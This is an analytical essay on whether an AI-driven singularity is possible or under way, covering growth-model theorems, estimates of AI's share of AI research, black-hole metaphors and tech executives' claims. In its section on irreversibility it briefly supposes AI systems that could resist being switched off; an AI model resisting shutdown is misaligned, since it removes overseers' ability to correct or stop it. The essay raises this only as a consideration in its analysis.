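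Ord's paper, published in August 2026, turns this observation into a theorem. Let $T_n$ be the time that the $n$th trip round the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time, and let $\Delta A_n$ be the amount of ability it adds. Ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

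If the times taken by successive generations add up to infinity, only finitely many generations are over by any given date, so their finite gains in ability add up to a finite total. If the times add up to a finite number but the gains do not, all the generations are over by a certain date, and ability passes any given level before that date.

Neither condition can make up for a failure in the other. In one of Ord's examples, each generation multiplies ability by $2^A$, where $A$ is the ability it already has, so ability grows much faster than exponentially with each generation. But the generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In another example, the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but the times shrink slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, and there is a singularity. It matters much more that the generations get shorter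 than that each one achieves more.

The argument does not require the time per generation to halve. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that it also works if the $n$th generation of machines is $n^2$ times as fast as the first, but not if it is only $n$ times as fast. If the first generation takes two years, all the generations in the $n^2$ case together take about 3.3 years.

Any fixed minimum on the generation time, however small, prevents ability from becoming infinite. Ord thinks there almost certainly is a minimum. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but the gains from this would soon run out unless it also changed the model itself. Training a new model takes months, and a new method of making chips can take decades. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a continuous model in which improvements feed back into research after a fixed delay. Even a short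 delay prevents ability from becoming infinite, though it still allows growth much faster than exponential.

This counts against a literal singularity but offers little reassurance about a practical one. If no doubling in Solomonoff's case can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. The speed never becomes infinite, but after five years the machines are about 262,000 times as fast as at the start, if nothing else has slowed them. Ord uses a much milder example. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, every year would bring a decade of progress. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentators, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence through successive generations of machines, which does not require anything to become infinite.

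Ord expects that an intelligence explosion would go through phases. Progress starts out exponential at a pace that human researchers set. It speeds up as machines take over the work and each cycle of improvement gets shorter. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new and much faster exponential, which eventually flattens as ability approaches a ceiling. The ceiling could be well below the physical limits on intelligence, because training data might run out first or the current type of neural network might reach its limits.

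He also warns against using METR's time horizon to identify the singularity. The time horizon could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening, because that would only mean that a model never fails at the kinds of task METR sets. Such a model could still be poor at learning new things from few examples.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of the hypothesis have not given good reason to expect the growth it requires. In the version he attacks, self-improving agents quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. According to the *Summary* of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he starts with the burden of proof. A long period of exponential or hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary prediction, so it deserves very little credence until someone gives strong reasons for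 it. Good's "unquestionably" is clearly not such a reason.

Thorstad's best-known objection is that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research. By one leading estimate, each unit of research achieved one-eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971. Research spending on drugs and agriculture has also produced less and less. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity compounds into a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

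Chalmers answered the worry about diminishing returns by arguing that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who was not very much more intelligent than an average person but whose work helped give the world the computer. The example only weakly supports the amplification premise, because it compares two points within the human range and doesn't show whether the twentieth generation of machines will find the next improvement as easily as the first did.

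The chip figures show an eighteenfold decline in research productivity over 43 years, with a doubling every two years, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. In Solomonoff's model, researchers who are twice as fast but have 14% more to do need 57% of the previous time. So $q$ is 0.57 instead of 0.5, and the infinite series takes 4.7 years instead of 4. The work per doubling would have to grow by 100% each time to prevent the explosion. The loop can therefore run away even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the number or speed of the researchers grows faster than the difficulty. However, the calculation overstates how easily this would happen, because chip research used equipment as well as labour, and faster thinking does not multiply equipment.

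The objection from bottlenecks is that when one part of a process improves quickly, the parts that don't improve limit the progress of the whole. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out a simple case in which two necessary steps use equal amounts of computing. If AI cuts the computing needed for one step to almost nothing but can't help with the other, the total falls by only about half, no matter how good the AI gets. They expect this to produce "growth spurts" that stall unless AI starts to improve the slow part as well.

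Computing power for experiments may be the most serious bottleneck in AI research. In September 2026, 22 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published a review of the evidence, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They conclude from the limited data that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they have to. Researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones, but the benefits of some ideas only appear at full scale.

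A further objection is that even a more intelligent scientist has to wait for chemical reactions and clinical trials to finish. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that choose hypotheses to test. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of picking at random. An agent with a probability of 0.9 can never be more than nine times as fast as one with 0.1, and in the simulations it was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast. Even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times quicker.

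The ninefold cap follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. His agents cannot invent a quicker test or replace an experiment with a calculation, although human scientists do both. His result is more convincing for biology and engineering than for AI research, where most experiments are computer programs. Luuk accepts that these limits are much weaker for purely digital work.

Whether returns to intelligence are diminishing can depend on the choice of scale. Sceptics also point to fields where progress looks slow and steady, such as chess, where programs have gained roughly the same number of Elo points (the standard rating of playing strength) each year. But Ord explains that Elo is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential improvement in the odds.

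*Rebooting the Singularity*, a later defence of the hypothesis, takes it to be the weaker claim that rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. One could accept that claim and still agree with Thorstad that nobody has shown that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His objections are much stronger against confident predictions of a long runaway than against the possibility of a few years of very fast progress. Data about AI research itself are the best way to judge how likely those few years are.

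### How much AI research AI systems now do

At the end of November 2025, a sceptic could argue that no AI system had ever improved itself in a sustained, open-ended way. El Louadi (2025) made this claim in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writing that every attempt had levelled off after one or two cycles. He also argued that research was hitting diminishing returns, because annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. The MMLU comparison is misleading because gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100%.

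Companies have since published figures on how much of their own research they hand over to AI systems. Chan and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues, and Li and colleagues collect the main ones. The companies themselves reported every figure in this table.

| Measure | Figure | Who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's share of approved code | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
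| Share of AI research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity with AI | About 4 times as high | Anthropic, in its report on Claude Mythos Preview |
| Productivity with AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | Technical workers in a METR survey |
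| Running time of AI agents | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Share of research computing used to run coding models | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, in July 2026 |

The rise from 1% to 26% is the most striking of these figures because it concerns whole pieces of research instead of lines of code. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and as a seller of AI systems it has an interest in the result. The OpenAI figures measure how much AI the company uses, not how much the AI achieves. OpenAI also notes that its computing power grew over the same period and that people still direct the work.

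The size of the productivity gains is also hard to interpret. An engineer who merges eight times as much code has probably not made eight times as much progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index has followed a nearly straight line since 2024, so the public record does not yet show a matching acceleration. It may be too early to see one, because most of the rise in AI-led research at Anthropic happened in the spring and summer of 2026.

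Other evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own found better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts did, and that an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. Workshops can be less strict than the main conference. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. So El Louadi's claim that people supply all the ideas is out of date, but his narrower claim that nobody has observed a sustained, self-driven runaway still holds.

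### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The fact that AI does a lot of AI research doesn't tell us whether the loop feeds itself. Cunningham and colleagues work out what it would take. They ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens when the product of three quantities is above 1:

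- how much faster AI methods improve when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI gets more capable;
- how much more capable AI gets when its methods improve.

They estimate the first quantity at about 1, because the efficiency of AI methods and the research effort behind them have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the Epoch index. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if the second quantity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

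Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that each point on the index has made research around 9% more productive since coding agents came out. Multiplying the three quantities gives about 0.6, so the loop speeds up progress but can't yet keep accelerating on its own. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so to reach the threshold, a year's progress in AI would have to make research eight to ten times as productive. At 9% a point, it makes research a bit less than four times as productive.

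They call the calculation rough, and their finding that the loop is still too weak is a reasonable best guess rather than a measurement. The 9% depends on self-reported productivity, and the threshold depends on how fast AI methods improve, for which they list estimates from 1.5 times a year (for small models) to ten times a year. If the true rate were ten times a year and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests, the threshold would be higher than 15%. They also think that the second quantity has been rising.

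The loop might also become strong enough in a narrow sense. AI systems could get very good at making AI training more efficient, where a computer can check the result, but improve less at work that is harder to check. AI research would then accelerate with little effect on most of the economy. Chalmers treats intelligence as a single quantity, so his argument does not account for this outcome.

Chan and colleagues look further ahead, to a time when AI does all AI research. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, whereas Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for ability that becomes infinite in finite time. In Chan and colleagues' account, whether progress accelerates depends on $r$, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1, because the growing workforce of AI researchers outpaces the growing difficulty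 of finding ideas, and fades if $r$ is below 1.

The best estimates cited, from three areas of AI research, put $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which there would be no explosion. The estimates may be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from that growth. But they may also be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training.

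With the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. This is Solomonoff's series again, with $q = 0.76$ and a first doubling of 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's rate takes about five weeks. At about 19 months the formula gives an infinite software quality, which Chan and colleagues take as a sign that the model has broken down by then.

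They estimate that OpenAI's computers alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. No one has tested these growth models on a workforce close to that size. They also conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They cite an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper for this, so the two papers should not count as independent findings.

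The 17-month calculation omits the generation time. Its ninth doubling takes about 16 days, but training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Developers may get round this by improving the same model repeatedly or by making training much faster. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far either approach can go. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, both for a model's main training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

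## The comparison with a black hole

People who announce that the singularity is close, or has begun, usually compare it to a black hole, although the arguments from growth curves and self-improving machines don't depend on the comparison. Physicists distinguish several features of a black hole, and people who make the comparison rarely say which one they mean.

### What happens to someone who falls in

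The simplest kind of black hole does not rotate. Its event horizon is a sphere of radius

$$r_s = \frac{2GM}{c^2}$$

where $M$ is the black hole's mass, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ is the speed of light. There is nothing at the horizon to touch. From outside it, an astronaut with a powerful enough rocket can still get away. Inside it, every path leads towards the centre, even the path of a ray of light that she aims straight outwards. She cannot return or send a message out, although light from outside still reaches her.

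Tidal forces arise because gravity pulls harder on the nearer end of a body than on the farther end. If the astronaut falls feet first, her feet accelerate more than her head. At the horizon the difference is about $hc^2/r_s^2$, where $h$ is her height, so the stretch there is weaker for larger black holes. The following values are for someone two metres tall.

| Mass (in suns) | Radius of the horizon | Stretch at the horizon (Earth's gravity = 1) | Longest time from the horizon to the singularity |
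| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30 km | 21 million | 0.00015 seconds |
| 4 million (about the size of the one at the centre of our galaxy) | 12 million km | 0.00013 | 62 seconds |
| 10 billion | 30 billion km | 0.00000000002 | 43 hours |

Tidal forces would kill her well before she reached the horizon of the smallest of these, but she would feel nothing at the horizon of the other two. *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post, says that the gravitational gradient rips apart anyone who gets near a horizon, which is true only of smaller black holes.

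General relativity breaks down at a black hole's central singularity. Inside the horizon, moving towards the centre is as unavoidable as moving forward in time, so the singularity is more like a date than a place. Physicists still discuss its shape, and Starr (2026), in *A Black Hole Singularity May Be a 3D Surface*, covers a study that treats it as a surface instead of a point. According to Focus.ua's Ukrainian report on the study, *Місце, де теорія відносності не діє*, the argument uses two observers who fall in from opposite sides. If the singularity were a point, both would have to arrive at the same event, but they cannot, because they lose all contact with each other before either reaches it.

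### Vinge's centre and Altman's horizon

In a 1983 column, Vinge compared the future with the centre of a black hole. The physicists' model fails there, so the comparison fits his later statement that people will have to throw out their models.

Later speakers have mostly preferred the image of the event horizon. *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* (Krüger, 2021) quotes Kurzweil as writing that people find it hard to see beyond the event horizon of the historical Singularity, just as they do with a black hole. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further that June in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human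 history is here* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman was saying that we are "in the singularity".

In *Will AI kill us all*, Sergiu Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, compares Vinge's use of the centre of a black hole with Musk's and Altman's use of its event horizon. He interprets the horizon as a point of no return that represents an AI system able to improve itself autonomously. Fortune (2025) likewise connected Altman's phrase with AI systems that had begun to improve their own code. Kurzweil used the same term to mean a limit on prediction, but neither Klainerman nor Fortune treats it that way.

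Krüger counts Vinge's column as an early use of the event horizon, although the sentence he quotes refers to the black hole's centre. The slip is easy to make, because Vinge called the centre "impenetrable" and the horizon hides it. But the horizon is also a point of no return, which is about control, while Vinge's claim was about knowledge. Evidence for one need not be evidence for the other.

### No way back, and no view in

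A black hole's point of no return is a poor match for technological change. Nothing that enters a black hole can leave, however powerful its engine, because of the shape of space-time. Some technological changes are also hard to undo. Nobody can make the world forget how to build a language model, and copies of a downloadable model remain even if its maker later withdraws it. But people can stop training new models and switch off the computers that run the old ones. The psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, says that we can "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and that greed is the main reason we don't.

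Marcus is right about the present, but switching AI off will become harder as economies come to depend on it, and would become much harder if AI systems could resist. Irreversibility in technology is therefore a matter of degree. AI leaders' behaviour suggests that they agree. *Is This the Singularity?* recounts how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and how Altman supported him. Slowing down would be pointless if AI had already crossed a real event horizon.

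Krüger begins his article with a glossary definition of the singularity as a black hole so strong that "no light can be shed on what lies beyond it". The comparison is supposed to explain why nobody can know what comes after the singularity, since no signal escapes from a black hole. But no signal reaches us from any part of the future, and people still forecast next week from regularities that they expect to continue. They could forecast the years after a singularity in the same way if they knew of suitable regularities.

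A horizon also doesn't stop physicists from predicting what happens beyond it. General relativity describes in detail what happens to the astronaut after she crosses, including the 62 seconds in the table. People outside can do that calculation as well as she can, but they can never check the result. So the horizon is a poor image for an unpredictable future, and Vinge's original comparison with the centre is better.

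The comparison with the centre of a black hole has a limit, because physicists expect a better theory to describe what happens there. Similarly, a forecasting model that assumes human researchers set the pace of progress will fail once machines set it, but another model may do better.

### Crossing without noticing

The closest similarity is that nothing marks the point of crossing. In summer 2026 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, told Business Insider that it may be impossible to know exactly when we have entered the singularity. According to The Week, he compared this with crossing a black hole's event horizon, after which a person is "forever separated from the rest of the universe", yet "everything still seems the same as before".

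Bostrom is right about the physics of a large black hole, and the economics of AI research offers a close parallel. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback loop becomes self-sustaining when a certain product passes 1. The day it rose from 0.99 to 1.01 would look like any other. The world's ordinary appearance is therefore weak evidence that we have not yet crossed a threshold.

It is also not evidence that one does, and Bostrom did not claim it was. He sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. Current systems do not keep learning as they work, so he compares using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

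An astronaut who feels nothing as she crosses a black hole's horizon can still work out that she has crossed it if she knows the black hole's mass and her distance from the centre. Someone who claims that humanity has crossed a horizon likewise needs a quantity, a threshold and a measurement. Cunningham and colleagues supply all three, and their rough estimate of 0.6 is below the threshold.

In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says that we could recognise the singularity only in hindsight. He adds that feeling that we are at a critical point is not evidence that we are, because we would feel the same at every point on an exponential curve.

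A black hole's event horizon is the boundary of the region from which light *never* escapes, so its position depends on what falls in later. If a large enough shell of matter is about to collapse around an astronaut, she may already be inside a horizon while everything near her is calm. A technological point of no return would also depend on later events. Whether people could still have turned back in 2025 depends partly on what governments and companies can and will do in 2027.

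*The event horizon is near* adds that to someone falling in, the horizon always appears to be further down. An astronaut would indeed see the blackness stay ahead of her even after she had crossed, but she would pass the horizon itself at a definite time on her own watch. The receding appearance resembles the history of AI forecasting. Krüger cites an analysis of past predictions in which experts and non-experts alike most often expected human-level AI in 15 to 20 years. Vinge fixed his dates, so his forecast could not slide in this way. But a line that keeps its distance as people approach is an ordinary horizon, like the one sailors see, which limits how far they can look and which they never cross.

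To a distant observer, an astronaut falling into a black hole appears to slow down and fade near the horizon without ever crossing it. In SciTechDaily's *New Theory Suggests We’ve Been Wrong About Black Holes for 60 Years*, the physicist Daryl Janzen argues that physicists have therefore mistaken an inevitable crossing for one that has happened. This view is contested, and the usual reply is that the astronaut crosses after a finite time on their own watch. The distinction is still useful for technology, because even a proof that runaway AI was inevitable would not show that it had started.

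### Unpredictable, irreversible and bad

The image of a black hole combines three claims about what follows a singularity: nobody can predict it, nobody can undo it, and it will be bad. None of these claims implies another. For example, nobody can predict the weather on a given afternoon next year, but it will pass and it may be pleasant. Eradicating smallpox was meant to be permanent, but people planned it and it was good. A winter flu epidemic is bad, but doctors expect it and it ends.

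The astronaut's fall is irreversible and bad but largely predictable. Tidal forces can kill her long before she reaches the horizon or long after she crosses it, so her death has less to do with the horizon than the image suggests. *Is This the Singularity?* uses tidal forces to represent the dangers on the way, and focuses less on the singularity itself than on "the forces that could tear us apart before we get there". This is a sensible use of the physics, because AI systems could do serious damage without ever improving themselves, while a self-sustaining loop of self-improvement might do none for years.

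Strong unpredictability also rules out confidence about the outcome, because if humans can know nothing about the world after a singularity, they cannot know whether it will enlighten or destabilise. This problem does not arise for the weaker claim that the details are unpredictable but some outcomes are more likely than others. Under that claim, irreversibility matters because it removes the chance to correct a mistake, though it does not make a mistake more likely.

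### Forecasts from beyond the horizon

Altman opens his essay by announcing that the horizon is behind us, then remarks that things are so far "much less weird" than one would expect. Robots are not walking the streets, and people still die of disease. He goes on to forecast the next ten years:

- 2026 will "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights.
- 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.
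- By 2030, one person will be able to get much more done than in 2020.
- In the 2030s, intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant", though people will still love their families and swim in lakes.
- By 2035, the discoveries are hard even to imagine, and might include the start of space colonisation or brain-computer interfaces of very high capacity.

He also says three things will drive this: researchers using AI to do faster AI research, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement"; robots that eventually build more robots; and automated data centres that bring the cost of intelligence down to nearly the cost of electricity.

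Such a future can lie behind a horizon if the horizon is a point of no return, since the astronaut can predict her last minute. But Altman never says what people can no longer undo, and his plan assumes that they can still direct what happens. He wants to solve the alignment problem, by which he means guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want in the long term, and then to spread access widely within limits that society sets.

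If the horizon is a limit on foresight, as it was for Kurzweil, then Altman contradicts himself by describing what lies beyond it. He writes that most of the path ahead "is now lit". His forecasts get vaguer further into the future, as most forecasts do, but they lose detail gradually, with no sharp cutoff. He also describes progress as exponential and "one smooth curve", which leaves no special date at which to put a horizon. The essay describes very fast progress that people can both foresee and direct, which is not a singularity in the usual sense.

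His forecast for 2026 has been fairly accurate. Klainerman reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that it released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October. Klainerman accepts that many of the claimed results are correct, but he doubts that AI can invent new concepts. He illustrates the difference with two nineteenth-century mathematicians. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher, and Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra.

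Altman's forecast came true on time if a proof like Abel's counts as a novel insight and the results hold up, but it has not clearly come true if only a theory like Galois's counts. A successful forecast would improve Altman's reputation as a forecaster, but it would weaken the idea that we were already past the limit of foresight when he made it.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI blogger Zvi responds to the essay passage by passage. He grants for the sake of argument that the takeoff has started, and calls the present the "calm before the storm". He points out that the world would not look strange just because superintelligence was close, but would once it was built. The essay predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, which Zvi takes to mean only that they will be alive, since people did both in 1000 BCE.

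Zvi's best objection is to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He writes that nobody adapts to decapitation, or to competition from something sufficiently more capable. He gives the example of chess, where a human and a program playing together could briefly beat a program alone, but soon the human added nothing. Altman relies on the industrial revolution, after which people found new jobs, but its machines did not outperform people at nearly everything.

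Zvi is right that a calm present gives no reason to expect a gentle future. An astronaut falling into the largest black hole in the table could have 43 uneventful hours after crossing the horizon, but she could not use them to predict how the fall would end. Zvi's argument does not show that the future will be turbulent, though. For that he needs separate reasons to think that superintelligence would be hard to control.

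### From the horizon to the frontier

Krüger, who studies the singularity as a cultural idea, argues that people treat a supposedly impenetrable boundary as something to cross because the singularity combines the event horizon with a much older American image, the frontier.

In his account, the frontier began as the line that Puritan settlers in seventeenth-century Massachusetts drew between their civilised and moral world and the wilderness. In the 1840s, supporters of expansion turned it into a national mission to carry progress and freedom across the continent. After settlers occupied the West, the idea of the frontier moved into science. Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's scientific adviser, called his 1945 report on research policy *Science – the Endless Frontier*, and it helped bring about the National Science Foundation. From the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill published designs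 for colonies in space, which he called the high frontier.

Films and television joined the image of the black hole with that of space as a frontier. *Star Trek* opened with the words "Space, the final frontier". In the Disney film *The Black Hole* (1979), a scientist expects to find ultimate truth on the other side of a black hole, and the surviving heroes fly through it, past a kind of hell and into a paradise full of light. Krüger concludes that the singularity remains impenetrable for humans, but that for artificial intelligence it is the start of unlimited expansion, in which humans may take part.

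This account makes good sense of Altman's essay, in which the horizon is behind us and the land beyond it is open for settlement. It is weaker as history, because Krüger shows that the images resemble each other and were widely available, but not that Vinge or Kurzweil took theirs from the frontier. Vinge's column appeared four years after the film, but that does not prove the film influenced him. Where an image comes from also does not affect whether a claim that uses it is true.

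### Literal, metaphorical or meaningless

In 2023 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published an argument for abandoning the concept altogether. It takes the form of a trilemma, which offers three ways to understand "technological singularity" and finds fault with each:

1. If the term is literal, it refers to a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Such points turn up in theories but probably never in nature.
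2. If the term is a metaphor for a radical transformation, the data do not settle whether the transformation is coming.
3. If the term is neither, it is nonsense, and so are the claims that a singularity is likely and that people should prepare for it.

The argument against a literal singularity is convincing, but showing that an infinity is an artefact does not show that nothing dramatic happens near it. One of the argument's own examples is water going down a drain. A simple formula makes the water's speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, so the speed at the centre would be infinite. No real water reaches that speed, but a whirlpool still forms.

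Chalmers had already taken this position, since his singularity does not require anything to become infinite. The reply in defence of the trilemma is that he must choose between the literal and the metaphorical horn. That reply fails because the claim that machines will soon design successors far more intelligent than any person is literal and involves no infinity, even if it is false.

The metaphorical horn depends on the difficulty of telling an exponential from an S-curve in the data so far. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil, but it is unrelated to metaphor, since a forecaster who never used the word "singularity" would face the same difficulty. The claim is still testable, because the curves separate as more data come in. The author follows Modis in concluding that technological growth is probably S-shaped, because natural growth is. If present data cannot distinguish the curves, that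 conclusion rests entirely on the comparison with nature.

Many testable claims are named after metaphors, including the greenhouse effect. A greenhouse stays warm mainly because the glass stops warm air from rising away, whereas the atmosphere warms the ground by absorbing and re-emitting infrared radiation. The metaphor is inaccurate, but scientists routinely measure the effect because they can define it without mentioning greenhouses. A claim about the singularity is likewise testable if it can be stated without its metaphor. "AI will do ten years' worth of research in one year" meets this condition, even if measuring it would take some work.

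The trilemma is strongest against claims that nobody has restated in other words. In The Week, Marcus complains that none of the executives who announce the singularity has defined it. He tries some meanings, including an age of abundance and technological growth beyond human control, and finds that neither of these has arrived. He could not have done that if the word were nonsense. But he had to supply the definitions himself, and nobody can check whether we are past the event horizon until Altman says what can no longer be foreseen or undone.

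## Technology leaders' claims that the singularity has begun

Between February 2025 and November 2026, founders or chief executives at five technology companies said publicly that the singularity had begun or was very near. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects most of their statements, and *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) gives the dates of those made in the spring and summer of 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) covers Altman's podcast appearance, Asianet Newsable (2026) covers a lecture by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and El Cronista (2026) covers Musk's most recent post. Few of the speakers defined "singularity", so most of the meanings in the table's third column are inferred from their other remarks.

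| Speaker and date | Words | Apparent meaning | Evidence offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, February 2025 | "we are on the event horizon of the singularity" | A boundary of some kind | None in the remark |
| Musk, January 2026 | "we have entered the singularity" | Unclear | None in the remark |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, 20 May 2026 | "in the foothills of the singularity" | A long ascent that has barely started | Progress in AI agents, which he called a dress rehearsal |
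| Musk, 22 July 2026 | "We are in the Singularity" | Unclear | None in the remark |
| Sam Altman, 25 July 2026 | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | The moment he and others used to discuss, not very seriously, over lunch | None in the remark |
| Patrick and John Collison of Stripe, August 2026 | "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity" | A sudden break in business activity, though they call the term "fuzzy" | Stripe's data on new firms |
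| Jack Clark, 17 October 2026 | "The singularity is here" | AI speeding up science until people struggle to keep up | AI results in mathematics, physics and biology |
| Musk, 22 November 2026 | That superintelligence has undeniably arrived, and welcome to the singularity | The arrival of superintelligence | None in the post, a reply to someone discussing the Riemann hypothesis |

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on 23 March 2026 that AGI had effectively already arrived, and Shivam lists this among the declarations about the singularity. But by August, unlike the other leaders described here, Huang was dismissing talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up", The Week reported. The two positions are consistent because, in Chalmers's terms, Huang accepts that machines have reached human level but not that they will soon go far beyond it. If he is right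 about AGI, human-level machines have existed for months without an obvious runaway. That supports his scepticism only mildly, because Chalmers's "soon after" can mean years.

### Stripe's new customers

The Collisons gave the only exact starting date, and their company, which processes payments for online businesses, has data to go with it. Stripe told Kahn that several measures had jumped in January 2026 and stayed high:

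- Incorporations through Atlas, a Stripe product that helps people form companies, more than doubled.
- New sign-ups rose 50% in a year, the biggest jump in Stripe's history.
- The median new customer of 2026 earned 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage.

The rise in median revenue is the most informative finding. When starting a business gets easier, one expects more half-hearted attempts, which should lower the median.

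Stripe's customers are not a fair sample of the economy, though. AI coding tools probably help online businesses most, and Stripe may also have taken customers from its rivals. Kahn cites a broader Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US Census data, which found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The change outside Stripe was therefore smaller and mainly among people working alone. The institute credits AI agents that do work for which founders once had to hire staff. Layoffs could produce a similar pattern if people who lost their jobs went into business for themselves.

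Stripe's 2026 figures could also reflect a single jump as people adopt a new tool, rather than an acceleration. Applications to start a business in the United States rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to about 5.4 million in 2021, during the pandemic, and then the growth largely stopped. If the singularity is supposed to be a self-reinforcing process, the figures for 2027 and 2028 matter much more than those for 2026.

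The Collisons also wrote that they had been running Stripe on the basis that the singularity had arrived. A company can only do that if it has some idea of what happens next, so they must think they have entered a period in which planning still has some use.

### Clark's 44 trillion dollars

Clark told finance officials in Bangkok, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, that this year had brought "convincing evidence" that the singularity had begun. According to Kahn, Clark took his definition of the singularity from Vinge, as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people will struggle to keep up with.

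In the account carried by Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), Reuters defined the singularity differently, as AI development outpacing human control. Clark's advice would make little sense under that definition, because people who had lost control could neither make rules that work nor supervise AI systems. He asked for "unusual and serious rules", said that there was a window of a few years in which to act, and predicted that every scientist would be able to supervise hundreds or thousands of expert AI systems.

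Anthropic's economists modelled a scenario in which the US economy grows from $30.77 trillion now to about $44 trillion by 2030, a figure that made headlines. Asianet Newsable calls the scenario extreme, and Clark himself said that it "sounds very outlandish". The press rounded the increase up to almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 9.4% a year for four years.

How remarkable that is depends on whether the $44 trillion includes inflation. If it does, ordinary growth of 4.5% a year (about 2% real growth plus 2.5% inflation) would already bring the economy to $36.7 trillion, and AI would have to make it about 20% bigger than that. If it doesn't, the US economy would have to grow more than four times as fast as usual. China's economy grew at close to 10% a year for three decades, and its government kept issuing five-year plans throughout. But China was mostly adopting methods that other countries had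 already invented, whereas the United States would have to invent new ones.

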